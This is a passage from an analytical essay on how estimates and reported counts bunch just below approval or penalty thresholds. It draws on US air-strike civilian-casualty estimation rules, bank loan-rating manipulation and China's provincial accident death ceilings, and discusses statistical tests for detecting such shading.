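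Another method is to check for a sudden jump in the number of records at the threshold. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, illustrated the idea with a doctor who plans to give a heart drug to everyone in waiting room A and a placebo to everyone in room B. If patients find out, room A will be crowded. His test sorts the records into narrow bins, none of which straddles the threshold, and smooths the counts separately on each side. It then measures the gap between the two curves at the threshold, as the difference between the logarithms of their heights, and calculates whether chance could explain it.

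The test performed well in simulations with as few as 1,000 records, where it raised a false alarm about 4 to 7 percent of the time. Few military units will have that many comparable strikes.

McCrary tried the test on two sets of American votes. In elections to the House of Representatives, he found no jump at the point where the Democratic candidate wins, as expected, since thousands of voters can't coordinate. In House members' votes on bills, he found strong evidence of a jump at the point where a bill passes. This doesn't mean that anyone miscounted, since members can trade votes, and bills that leaders expect to pass narrowly may be the most likely to reach the floor.

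Real mitigation can also produce a spike just below the threshold. McCrary uses "manipulation" for any change people make to a figure because of a rule, including by changing the facts. His examples include an employer who hires 14 people instead of 15 because a civil rights law applies from 15 employees. The records would show too many firms with 14 employees, though every count would be true. If commanders respond to a threshold of 30 expected deaths by changing the hour or the weapon until they expect 29, their honest records will also show a spike.

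Rounding can also look like shading, because people like to report figures such as 20 and 30. If strikes expected to kill more than 30 people need higher approval, rounding puts extra cases just within the junior commander's authority. If the rule starts at 30 instead, those cases fall just outside that authority and could hide some shading. An analyst can look for similar clusters at 20 and 40, where no approval depends on the figure, and check whether the cluster at 30 is unusually large.

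The tests can also miss manipulation when people push figures in both directions. McCrary imagines teachers who lower some pupils' scores to get them into summer school and raise others' to keep them out. If they move equal numbers of pupils each way, the test finds no jump. The same would happen in the earlier example where half the estimators wanted to avoid escalation and half wanted it. There would be 25 cases at 29 and 25 at 30, instead of ten at each, so the two sides of the threshold would still match.

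Even a clear spike does not show what caused it. In *Bunching at the Kink*, Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf studied older Americans whose annual drug spending clustered around a gap in their insurance cover. They found that different economic models could fit the basic pattern but made very different predictions about spending under other insurance plans.

Shading is easier to detect if the organisation changes its process and the analyst can compare records from before and after. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues made such a comparison in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, using New York's high school exit exams, which schools used to mark themselves. They estimated that teachers had inflated about 40% of scores near the pass marks, and a series of reforms then ended the practice. If a spike in scores at the pass mark disappears when somebody else does the marking, but the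 pupils and the pass mark stay the same, real improvement in the pupils' work is unlikely to have caused it.

### Comparing estimates with outcomes

Actual death counts help to show whether estimates were shaded or the strikes were changed to reduce harm. In the model of shading, the fifty strikes reported at 29 expected deaths have honest estimates averaging 31, so they should kill an average of about 31 people. If commanders had instead changed the strikes to bring the expected deaths down to 29, the average should be about 29.

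Estimates just below the threshold have to be compared with others from the same source. If a poor blast model understates deaths by a tenth everywhere, strikes estimated at 29 will kill about 32 on average without any shading. A larger understatement just below the threshold than elsewhere on the scale suggests that the threshold is influencing the estimates. Estimates well below it, perhaps from 15 to 25, may be the most useful comparison because nobody had a reason to alter them. Those just above it may be less useful because the approver may have refused those strikes or insisted on changes.

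Telling a shaded estimate from an honest one takes a lot of data when harm varies widely from case to case. Suppose deaths in strikes estimated to kill 29 people have a standard deviation of 15. An analyst would need (2 × 15 / 2)², or 225, such strikes for an average excess of 2 deaths over the estimate to be twice its standard error. She would need more if she were unsure how large the excess is in strikes with other estimates. She also needs a reliable count of the dead, and a unit that understated the expected deaths may be just as reluctant to report the actual ones.

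It doesn't prove that anyone lied if deaths exceed estimates that were just below the threshold. Motivated judgement and selective re-estimation also produce this excess, as does sincere mitigation that works less well than the planners hoped. Choosing the lowest of several honest estimates can have a similar effect. The outcome test is therefore better at showing honesty than dishonesty. If many estimates of 29 deaths are followed by an average of 29, the estimators were probably honest, or at least accurate.

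### Reading the revisions

A log of every version of an estimate can show how the final figure came about. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) uses an unusually complete log from a large European bank, covering 242,011 consumer loan applications between 2008 and 2010. Loan officers entered facts such as income and debts, and a computer rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The bank automatically rejected anyone rated worse than a fixed cut-off.

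Loan officers couldn't override a rejection, but they could change the facts they had entered and ask for a new rating. Their bonuses depended on the volume and terms of their loans, and didn't fall if borrowers later defaulted. The bank's official records kept only the last attempt, but one risk management system kept them all, and the officers generally didn't know about it.

Ratings improved by an average of 0.608 notches between the first and last attempts when the first attempt failed, but by only 0.023 notches when it passed.

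Some downward revisions are honest. In the strike example, where the true figure is 32, a first estimate of 30 or more is likely to be too high, so an honest second estimate will be lower about two times in three. A log in which most revisions go down is therefore weak evidence of shading. The evidence would be stronger if nearly all the revisions went down, or if the revised figures kept landing just under the threshold.

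Berg and colleagues had a better test because the bank moved the cut-off, and ordinary typing errors wouldn't have moved with it. Until the end of 2008 an applicant needed a rating of 14 or better, and from January 2009 a rating of 11 or better. Officers then made an average of 0.83 more attempts on applications that first came out at 12, which had previously been good enough. They generally made fewer attempts on those rated 15 or worse, now further from the cut-off.

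Officers who honestly corrected mistakes, but only looked for them after a rejection, would also have followed the cut-off. To tell correction from manipulation, Berg and colleagues turned to defaults in the following twelve months:

| Final rating and period | Default rate with one or two attempts | With more than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 14, before the change | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| 11, after the change | 7.83% | 10.11% |

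The extra defaults appeared only at the cut-off. After the change, for example, loans rated 9 defaulted slightly less often if they had taken more than two attempts. Berg and colleagues concluded that officers were manipulating the facts. But selective, honest correction is harder to rule out than their two-way comparison suggests, because an officer who fixes only the errors that hurt an applicant leaves in the ones that help.

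Other details do point to manipulation. If the revisions had corrected real mistakes, the change in an applicant's rating should have helped to predict default, but Berg and colleagues found that only the initial rating did. Defaults were also higher when officers spent less time on each attempt, and when they reduced the applicant's recorded debts and costs. An officer can lower debts and costs by leaving something out, whereas adding income or assets requires documents. A later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), found that officers with poor sales manipulated more towards the end of the year.

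An officer's changes to one loan application in May 2009 are hard to explain as honest error. The customer wanted to borrow €4,000, and the officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating came out at 12, one notch too low for approval. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which brought the rating to 11. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail again, put them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

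Few logs will reveal this much once staff know about them, because people can try out figures on paper before entering any. Practised staff may also leave fewer attempts in the log. Loans from officers who had used the rating system more often in recent months defaulted more often, and Berg and colleagues suggest that these officers needed fewer attempts to get the rating they wanted.

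## Civilian casualty thresholds in air strikes

US air strikes are a well-documented case of an approval threshold based on expected civilian casualties. The Pentagon has released two editions of its method for estimating casualties, and several officers have described how they used it. We can learn a good deal from these sources about how an estimate might come out too low, but much less about how often anyone lowered one on purpose.

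### How an analyst reaches a casualty figure

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) divides the work into five levels. (The Joint Chiefs are the heads of the US armed services. The edition that replaced this one is classified.)

At each of the first four levels, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target, using a radius from a table. The radius allows for the weapon's effects and for how far it may miss. If the area contains no civilians, protected buildings or other objects of concern, the analyst rates the strike "low" and stops. Otherwise she rates it "high" and moves to the next level, where she assumes a more specific weapon with tighter restrictions.

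| Level | What the analyst adds | What a "low" rating allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One radius covering almost every conventional weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | A radius for precision-guided weapons | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | The construction of nearby buildings, assuming that civilians are indoors | That warhead, usually set to burst underground or inside the target |
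| 5 | A number of casualties | A strike at times when the number is no higher than the cut-off |

Level 1 also includes checks on whether the target is what planners think it is, whether civilians use it too, and whether hitting it could release chemicals or cause a flood. A building that serves both soldiers and civilians needs a level 5 estimate regardless of the other levels.

Analysts produce a casualty figure only at level 5. A strike rated low at level 4 may still hurt people, but it has no casualty figure to compare with a threshold. The level 3 radius ends where a standing, unprotected person has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. The level 4 radius ends where the blast would do less than 1% structural damage to a building. The Joint Chiefs admit that nobody has properly measured the danger from debris thrown out by the blast.

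At level 5, the analyst makes this calculation for each affected building:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The analyst takes the number of people from a regional table with separate entries for building types such as homes, schools and shops. For precision weapons, the casualty factor for people indoors is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if the building touches only the outer half. The analyst calculates separate totals for day, night and special occasions such as religious festivals, and rounds them up.

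She then compares the totals with the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value* (NCV). Until 2018, a US strike needed higher approval if its expected civilian casualties exceeded this number. If the total for at least one time of day is at or below the NCV, the strike is classed as "low" and may go ahead at that time. With an NCV of 30, for example, a strike expected to cause 30 civilian casualties would be classed as low. If every total is higher than the NCV, the strike is "high" and needs the approval of the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated that power.

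According to an earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), the Secretary of Defense or the President, not the analyst, sets the thresholds and decides who may approve what in each operation. In the 2009 edition, the estimate covers people injured as well as killed. Press accounts of these rules usually refer to deaths, but comparing the estimate with deaths alone could make an estimator look too cautious.

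### Which inputs can move the figure

Suppose a bomb aimed at a military office would affect half of the apartment building next door. The building measures 100 by 50 feet and has four floors, so 10,000 of its 20,000 square feet are affected. The population density table gives 3.2 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 1.5 by day, and the casualty factor is 1. The estimate is therefore 32 casualties at night and 15 by day. If the non-combatant casualty cutoff value (NCV) is 30, only the night estimate exceeds it.

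| Change | New estimate |
|---|---|
| Strike by day | 15 |
| Use a smaller bomb or move the aimpoint, so that the building touches only the outer half of the radius | 8 or fewer |
| Put the affected share of the building at 45% instead of 50% | 29 |
| Replace the table's figure with 2.9 people, based on recent surveillance | 29 |
| Judge that a wall or another building shields this one | 0 |

The first two changes are mitigation because they make the strike safer. The other three change only what the analyst believes about the same strike, and each could be correct. Analysts round the affected share to the nearest 5%, so the estimate may be 32 casualties rather than 29 because someone looking at an image thinks 48% of the building is exposed rather than 47%.

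Some precautions reduce the danger to civilians without lowering the casualty estimate. In weapons tests, most of the lethal effects occurred ahead of the warhead along its path, so a pilot can protect a building by approaching from the right direction. But the formula has no term for direction, and the 2015 edition makes attack headings optional for precision weapons. Human Rights Watch reported that the computer model used in 2003 did account for the attack angle. A commander who cares only about staying under the threshold has no reason to take a precaution that the formula leaves out, unless it also changes what counts as shielded.

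The method has some protection against low estimates, because the population tables use maximum densities and the analyst must tell the commander which assumptions she made. But she must also discuss other options with the weapons planner if the estimate is "undesirably high", and she has no matching duty if it is suspiciously low. Discussing other options is a sensible way to find safer plans, but requiring a second look only at high estimates can also bring an estimate below a threshold without anyone lying.

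Other errors don't come from the analyst's judgement. The method leaves out passers-by whose presence nobody can predict, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions, such as those from stored ammunition. It also doesn't account for misidentified targets, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff say cause most incidents of civilian harm. The Joint Chiefs tell analysts never to present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count". But an approval threshold of 30 requires officials to treat an estimate near 30 as precise, because estimates of 29 and 31 need different levels of approval.

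### From a missed strike to the rule of thirty

Senior officers reviewed strikes that endangered civilians before there was a numerical casualty threshold. In February 1991, a US strike on the al-Firdos bunker in Baghdad killed about 288 Iraqis sheltering there. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who was running the war, then personally reviewed every proposed target and reportedly called off some strikes, according to Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007).

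The numerical threshold came later. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who headed the cell operating Predator drones on 7 October 2001, traced it to a failed attempt that day to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He told Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, that the drone had found Omar leaving his house in Kandahar with four other people. The general in charge wanted to strike, but a lawyer watching the same pictures at Central Command's headquarters in Florida said that the four were civilians. Gersten replied that they were bodyguards, but he couldn't prove it, and Omar drove away.

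Several months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on civilian casualty cut-offs in advance. By Gersten's account, the main purpose was to have an answer for lawyers and other "second guessers". If the cut-off was six and there were four bystanders, the commander could strike without further argument.

By Gersten's account, the threshold told senior officials which strikes to look at and protected the commander from interference in all the others. An estimate below the cut-off therefore helped him even if his superiors would have approved a higher one, because it ended the discussion. Gersten is one participant, speaking about twenty years later, and he disliked the rule, so he may have understated any concern for civilians at the conference.

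By the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the threshold was thirty civilian casualties. The accounts that set it at more than thirty come from newspaper reports published on 20 July that year. Dawn relayed Gordon's *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* (2003), a New York Times report, and Human Rights Watch cited a Washington Post article from the same day.

Later accounts of the threshold differ. Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting at the start of the war, told Salon that a strike needed higher approval "if you hit 30", but in an email to the same reporter he defined high collateral damage as "over 30". Common Dreams' *How many civilian deaths are acceptable* (2009) reprinted a question that Senator John Kerry put to the Pentagon that year about a threshold of 50 deaths. Kerry cited the New York Times of 20 July 2003, so he may have confused the number of deaths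 with the number of strikes.

The early reports are the better guide. They are consistent with the later written method, under which an estimate equal to the cut-off counted as low, but they don't show how an estimate of exactly thirty was treated.

The number of strikes sent up for approval is harder to determine. Moseley's total of more than fifty is about twice the number of targets on the high-damage list that a Central Command official described to Human Rights Watch. The list may cover only targets chosen before the war, while Moseley's total may include targets identified during the fighting, or several strikes on one target.

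Rumsfeld may not have approved every request, although Moseley and Business Insider say he did. Garlasco remembered two exceptions, the Al-Rasheed hotel and the Ministry of Information, both of which had foreign journalists inside. Officials may have removed these from the list before anyone made a formal request. It is clear that Rumsfeld personally approved at least a few dozen strikes above a threshold of about thirty expected civilian deaths, and that he refused hardly any.

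### An approver who always says yes

The military had dropped the figure of thirty by 2007, when Salon reported that the approval process was classified. Colonel Gary Crowder, the deputy director of the air operations centre in Qatar, said that the expected number of civilian casualties still determined who could approve a strike. NATO forces in Afghanistan had a stricter rule for strikes they planned in advance, which was not to attack a compound if they had reason to think even one civilian was inside.

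The term NCV was in use by 2011, and the values became prominent in the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Each value depended on the target. Gersten, by then a deputy commander in that campaign, recalled a value of thirty for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. For most targets, the value stayed at zero during much of the Obama administration, until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016.

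When Gersten expected to exceed the value, he asked for a higher one. He first called his own commander, who eventually told him to call Central Command instead, then headed by General Lloyd Austin, later Secretary of Defense. Gersten said that he had woken Austin at night to ask for an NCV of 15, and that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best.

The figure of 100 is surely not literal, and Gersten may have avoided asking for anything Austin would refuse. Still, if approval was this easy, there was little reason to shade estimates. In the earlier model, escalation carried a penalty of 10 for the estimator, and she shaded honest estimates of 30 through 33. If a quick phone call reduces that penalty to 1, she shades only an honest 30, and the effective threshold falls from 34 to 31. Gersten's story fits this prediction, since he openly told his superiors that he expected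 14 or 15 casualties when he could have looked for a way to report none.

The same change also weakens the incentive for mitigation. In the earlier example, a commander with an honest estimate of 33 changed the hour of the strike because doing so was a burden of 5 to him and escalation was a burden of 10. If the burden of escalation is only 1, he phones for approval and keeps the original hour. An approver who always agrees quickly may therefore get honest figures but more dangerous strikes. Commanders who care about civilians will take precautions anyway, but not because of the threshold.

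A threshold has some value even if the approver never refuses a strike. Someone has to wake a general and tell him how many civilian casualties are expected, and some proposals will look worse to the caller than they did in the operations room. The approver also learns how much harm his forces expect to do, and can start refusing strikes if the estimates rise. But he learns this only if he pays attention, and an officer who thinks the calls aren't worth his time may tell his deputy to stop making them.

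Gersten said that when there was time to discuss a target, the discussion took hours. An officer who expected that delay would have had more reason both to redesign the strike and to shade the estimate downward than one who expected quick approval.

### Why the Pentagon dropped the number

The Pentagon stopped using NCVs in 2018. Its spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that officials had removed them from doctrine "because we did not find them to be either effective or useful".

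Gersten objected that no number agreed in advance could allow for the confusion and speed of combat, and that commanders spend their careers learning to make such judgements. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general, objected specifically to a threshold of zero. The law of war allows some attacks that will kill civilians, but forbids those that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. Deptula argued that a rule stricter than this prolongs a war and gives a group like the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

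Part of this objection is about the level of the threshold. An NCV of zero didn't prohibit strikes that would kill civilians, because a commander could request a higher limit and, by Gersten's account, would get it. The delay in asking was still a drawback, and Deptula's point is strongest where approval was slow or where commanders took zero as a prohibition.

Sarah Holewinski, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018 and then joined Human Rights Watch, defended the thresholds as a "forcing mechanism". Without them, she argued, officials could enter a new theatre of war without having to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. That discussion takes place when officials choose the number, so her argument doesn't depend on accurate estimates or on an approver ever refusing a strike.

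Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that civilians fare better when the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV) is lower, because commanders get a clear message from the top. He also thought that people who fight from the air are too cut off from the population below to do without such a check. But the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016, during the battle for Mosul, and heavy fighting in a crowded city would have killed more civilians under any rule. Woods may well be right, but we can't use the change in deaths over that period to separate the effect of the looser rules from the effect of the fighting.

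The Pentagon's case has a similar weakness. Howard also said it was generally not practical to produce statistics on whether a particular estimating tool reduces civilian casualties, because so many other things affect them. The same is true of a cut-off value, and if officials couldn't isolate its effect, they had little basis for calling it ineffective except the impressions of the officers it constrained.

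Waldman and Paradis's 2022 account shows that strikes were still referred for higher approval after the numerical casualty threshold was removed. But without a common cut-off, outsiders have a harder time telling which strikes should have been referred.

### Is there evidence of shading?

Neither Garlasco nor Gersten accuses anyone of falsifying an estimate. Garlasco comes closest when he describes planning before the 2003 war. He wrote to Salon that about 300 targets had casualty estimates over thirty. The Air Force then tried different angles, fuzes and bomb weights, and "got that number down to about 25".

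He seems to have meant that the number of targets on the high-damage list fell to about 25, since the Central Command official's list had twenty-four to twenty-eight targets. If so, planners removed about 275 targets from the high-damage list by redesigning the strikes or dropping them. He could also have meant that the expected deaths from each strike fell to about 25.

This is strong evidence that planners did a lot of work when an estimate was over thirty, but weak evidence of shading, because a smaller bomb or a better fuze does reduce harm, and planners had legal and moral reasons to make such changes even without a threshold. Still, conditions favored estimates that were too low. Planners knew the threshold and could choose from many combinations of weapon, fuze and angle. If they chose the combination with the lowest estimate, deaths would on average exceed the estimate even if everyone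 was honest. Their population data were also poor. Garlasco said they used old census figures, which built a bias into the models. This could have made the estimates too low or too high.

The deaths that Human Rights Watch documented don't show that anyone shaded the estimates downward either. Its investigators examined four strikes on Iraqi leaders, which killed one, six, seventeen and eighteen civilians. Even accurate forecasts would not have sent any of these strikes to Rumsfeld under the rule.

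A proper test of whether estimates are shaded to stay under a cut-off would compare many of them with the deaths that followed. Garlasco, who later monitored strikes in Afghanistan for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that in more than twenty years he had not seen the Pentagon do this. Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff in 2010, rejected the claim that such statistics were impractical. He said they were needed because of the "differences we observe between predicted and actual" damage. He didn't say whether the predictions were too low or too high, or whether the differences were larger near a cut-off, so his remark is better evidence that the estimates need calibration than that they are shaded.

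Counting the dead is a large part of the problem. Garlasco said that investigators in Afghanistan stopped visiting strike sites in 2015. According to ProPublica, the research organisation RAND found that in Raqqa, the Islamic State's stronghold in Syria, military leaders too often dismissed reports of civilian casualties and too rarely learned from strikes that went wrong. For a 2021 New York Times investigation, the journalist Azmat Khan obtained more than 1,300 of the military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties. These are valuable for showing how individual strikes failed, but they can't show how often the estimates were right because they leave out strikes after which nobody reported harm.

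We can't test for bunching in the 2003 figures because Moseley, Garlasco and the Central Command official gave only totals, not the estimate for each strike. We know that roughly 25 targets stayed above the threshold, but not how many of the others ended up with estimates of 28 or 29.

Even complete records from Iraq and Syria might not help much in detecting shaded estimates, because the cut-off was so often zero. An honest estimate for most strikes in open country would be zero, so a large cluster there would be normal. The method also rounds any fraction up to one, so an analyst can't get from two casualties to zero by slightly adjusting the population density. She has to decide that the building is empty, shielded or outside the hazard area. If she decides this at level 4, she never produces a casualty figure, and investigators would have to look for shading in the descriptions of buildings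 instead of the numbers.

A low estimate of civilian deaths doesn't prove that anyone wanted it to be low. On 17 March 2017, for example, a US aircraft bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building in west Mosul, and more than 100 civilians died. The Pentagon concluded that the bomb had set off explosives planted by the Islamic State. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that the civilians were there. The investigating officer found that the general would have refused if he had known. A casualty threshold could not have stopped the strike without that knowledge, and nothing in this account suggests that anyone wanted a low estimate.

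### Strikes outside the estimate

There is better evidence that forces avoided the estimating process altogether. The Joint Chiefs of Staff stated in 2009 that the method does not limit a commander's right of self-defence and should not be the sole reason for delaying an urgent strike. The method also doesn't apply to many guns and rockets that aircrews aim directly at a target. For fleeting targets, the 2015 edition allows aircrew or troops on the ground to make a "field" estimate, often verbally.

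These exceptions are reasonable, because soldiers under fire can't wait for someone to measure the floor area of nearby houses. But the exceptions cover many strikes. Strikes planned in advance were a minority in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Crowder said in 2007 that most of the civilians killed by air strikes there died when aircraft came to the aid of troops in combat, when there was no time for a formal estimate.

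In 2021 the New York Times reported on Talon Anvil, a secret US strike cell that directed attacks on the Islamic State in Syria. Former officials said that the cell avoided the normal safeguards by describing its strikes as self-defence, including some where there was little or no fighting nearby. If they were right, relabelling a strike was safer for an officer than understating its expected casualties, because a self-defence strike needs no formal estimate that somebody might later compare with the actual death toll.

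The incentive is the same in both cases. Waiting for approval could mean losing the target, and a claim of self-defence was hard for anyone far away to dispute. A lower cut-off would have strengthened the incentive to claim self-defence, because more strikes would have needed approval. The evidence that strikes were relabelled as self-defence is still testimony, much of it anonymous, and some of the strikes must have protected troops who were in real danger.

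### The position in 2026

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a broader plan to reduce civilian harm. A missile strike in Kabul the year before had killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, and the New York Times had published its investigation of other strikes. Under the plan, specialists would map where civilians live and move before each operation began, then investigate reports of harm afterwards and use the lessons in training. The plan didn't rely on a casualty number. Around 200 people worked on it, including about 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon.

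The specialists could have supplied some of what the old threshold lacked by giving commanders better information before a strike and a better count of civilian casualties after it. Critics replied that the laws of war and existing procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate.

ProPublica reported in March 2026 that, according to former staff, about 90% of the programme had disappeared under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Most commands had at most one adviser left. Central Command's team of ten had shrunk to one before officials refilled "a handful" of posts for the war with Iran. The Center still existed because officials can't close it without Congress's approval, but a former adviser said it had no mission or budget.

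More than a dozen current and former national security personnel, nearly all of them anonymous, also told ProPublica that President Trump and his aides had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and widened the categories of people and places that forces may attack. The Pentagon and the White House did not respond to ProPublica's questions. Its report doesn't give the new approval levels, so it doesn't show how many strikes now go ahead without a senior decision.

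Letting lower-ranking officers approve strikes reduces the temptation to understate civilian harm, because an officer who can already approve a strike gains nothing by doing so. But senior officials then see fewer of the dangerous strikes. Mistakes are also more likely to go uncorrected when fewer specialists check for civilians beforehand or count the dead afterwards, whatever the estimators' motives.

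On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 165 people, most of them children under twelve, according to Iranian health officials. Several news organisations concluded that the United States had probably carried it out. Trump blamed Iran, and Hegseth said in March that the strike was under investigation. The school stood a few yards from a naval base and had once been part of it, although maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013. If US planners chose the target and still thought the building belonged to the base, they could have estimated that no civilians would be killed or injured there without anyone deliberately lowering the estimate.

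## Thresholds in safety and public regulation

The US military has not published its casualty estimates for individual strikes, so outsiders can't check whether they bunch just below the approval threshold. China's work-safety regulator, by contrast, for years published each province's accidental deaths next to the number the province was supposed to stay under.

### China's death ceilings

In January 2004 the State Council, China's highest administrative authority, called for targets to reduce accidental deaths. The State Administration of Work Safety, the national regulator, then gave every province annual "death ceilings". One covered all accidents, and others covered categories such as coal mining, railways, fires and road traffic. If a province exceeded a ceiling, its officials' chances of promotion fell. In an American Economic Association interview, *Staying beneath the death ceiling*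 (2017), the economist Raymond Fisman gave the example of a provincial leader who might have up to 1,300 workplace deaths without any harm to his career, but would probably be held back by 1,301.

The provinces reported deaths every quarter, and the *People's Daily*, the national newspaper, printed the figures. Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, so the programme appeared to succeed.

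Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, collected these figures by hand and got some of the missing ones from the regulator. For all accidents combined, they had 248 annual totals from 31 provinces over eight years. They divided each total by the province's ceiling, so a result above 1 means the province exceeded its ceiling and failed.

The ratio of the total to the ceiling averaged 0.94, with many values at 1 or just below it and very few just above. McCrary's test for a jump at a threshold gave a gap of 2.72, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. If this is the log difference the test normally reports, totals just above the ceiling were about one-fifteenth as common as totals just below it. The seven narrower categories that Fisman and Wang studied also had significant breaks at the ceiling.

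They read this as manipulation partly because of its timing. A province on course to reach exactly its ceiling would have used about three quarters of it by the end of September. The September totals showed no clear break at that point except in coal mining, where many provinces were already close to the full year's ceiling. In the other categories, a sharp break appeared only in the last quarter, when officials could see how close they were to the ceiling. The break was also smallest for fires and for accidents that killed three or more people, which are harder to hide or reclassify.

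The timing alone doesn't show that officials underreported deaths, because an official close to the ceiling in October could also close dangerous mines until the new year. The sharp drop in the number of totals just above the ceiling is better evidence. An average province reported about 2,960 accidental deaths a year, or roughly 740 in the last quarter. Even if every death were independent of the others, chance would typically move that quarter's total up or down by about 27, nearly 1% of the annual figure. Officials who used only safety measures to land just under the ceiling would therefore exceed it in many years, and the drop would be gradual. Accidents that kill several people at once would make it more gradual still. Officials also couldn't close the roads, where nearly 80% of the deaths happened.

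Fisman and Wang could not determine how much safer China became. The provinces may have prevented many deaths and adjusted only the last few on paper, or they may have achieved nearly all of the reported reduction by altering records. The researchers lacked the reliable data on industrial output or safety spending that they needed to distinguish these possibilities.

They noticed that the official figures looked too low from the start. In 2005 China's reported rate of road deaths was about half the US rate, and its reported rate of workplace deaths was about equal to the US rate, although China was much poorer. But this is evidence of under-reporting in general. A ceiling gives officials no obvious reason to hide deaths when the number is already well below it.

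### How a death stops counting

Some of the manipulation relied on how deaths were defined. A road victim's death counted towards the ceiling only if it happened within seven days, and after that it counted as a natural death. Fisman and Wang cite a Chinese newspaper report on officials' incentive to keep badly injured people alive for a week, especially near the end of the year. In 2007 the regulator issued a note, which had no legal force, to clarify which deaths counted. Under the note, for example, deaths at unlicensed firms were still workplace deaths.

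Fisman told the American Economic Association, "We are not claiming that deaths went unreported." He claimed only that officials found some way to fudge the numbers. Of the five ways to end up below a threshold, relabelling best fits the evidence here, though the evidence doesn't rule out that officials left deaths out.

Many provinces also made the promotion of local officials depend on staying within local ceilings. Fisman and Wang estimated that such rules cut a province's chance of exceeding its own ceiling by about 10 percentage points, from 19%, although the estimate is imprecise. Below the ceiling, the spread of results was almost the same with and without the rules, so the rules seem to have changed the totals mainly where a province would otherwise have exceeded its ceiling. Fisman and Wang suggest that the rules may have made it easier for officials at different levels to agree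 on what to report.

Liu (2023), in *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, used differences between industries to look for misreporting. Liu compared provinces that had added a "death cap" to their safety targets with provinces that had not yet done so. Reported deaths fell by 33.8% in provinces with a cap, but the whole decline came from sectors where rival officials could not easily see the deaths. Road deaths, which are hard to hide from a neighbouring province, showed no clear change. In the other sectors, the estimates in Liu's *Online Appendix* (2023) imply a fall of about 42%.

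Liu concluded that officials told the truth where their competitors could catch them lying. That may be right, but real improvements could produce the same pattern, because a governor can make mines safer more quickly than he can make drivers careful. Fisman and Wang's finding of a break at the ceiling in road deaths is also awkward for Liu's argument, though the two findings are compatible if officials reported most road deaths honestly and reclassified a few at the end of the year.

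### Did safety improve anyway?

In China's coal mines, at least, safety almost certainly improved. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, concluded that misreporting could hardly account for the remarkable improvement in the official figures. The size of the decline supports him. Reported coal deaths fell from 3.85 per million tonnes in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019. If the 2001 figure was accurate and nothing had improved, mines in 2019 would have had to hide about 47 of every 48 deaths.

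This doesn't show that the ceilings saved those lives. Wright gives weight to economic development, changes in the labour market and the financial health of the industry. Chan and Gao (2012), in *Death versus GDP!*, saw the fall in deaths as evidence that the targets worked, but also linked them to more dishonest reporting. Both effects are plausible, because an official who wants to stay under a ceiling can try to prevent deaths and still misreport the total if those efforts aren't enough.

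### What carries over to forecasts

A death ceiling resembles an approval threshold in the most important respect, since the people who face consequences if the figure is too high also control the figure. If officials can manipulate a count of deaths, they can probably manipulate a forecast more easily.

Other lessons apply less well. A sharp break at the threshold counts against China's provinces, but it would prove little about a commander, because a commander can bring a forecast down to exactly 29 through real mitigation.

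The pressure also differs, because losing a promotion is worse than waiting for a general's signature. A ceiling also applies to the year's total, so the temptation grows as the total rises, whereas an approval threshold usually applies to each action separately.

Provinces also had a reason not to report too few deaths. Fisman and Wang found that one year's reported deaths strongly predicted the next year's ceiling, so a province that reported very few could expect a lower ceiling. They found no sign that anyone inflated a total for this reason. A commander who estimates 12 deaths doesn't normally face a lower approval threshold afterwards, so he lacks even this small incentive to avoid low estimates.

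### Deaths that decide who investigates

China has another rule that works more like escalation. In its 2007 regulation on reporting and investigating work accidents, China's State Council (*生产安全事故报告和调查处理条例*, 2007) sorted accidents into four classes. The class determines which level of government investigates:

| Deaths in the accident | Who investigates |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | County government |
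| 3 to 9 | Prefecture government |
| 10 to 29 | Provincial government |
| 30 or more | State Council |

An accident with exactly 30 deaths counts as one with "30 or more", because the regulation defines "or more" to include the number itself. Serious injuries or financial losses can also put an accident into a higher class, so an accident with 100 serious injuries goes to the State Council even if nobody dies.

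A mine manager has good reason to fear the higher classes, which bring heavier penalties and investigators who are less likely to know him. Local officials may also fear the higher classes, since they are responsible for mine safety in their area.

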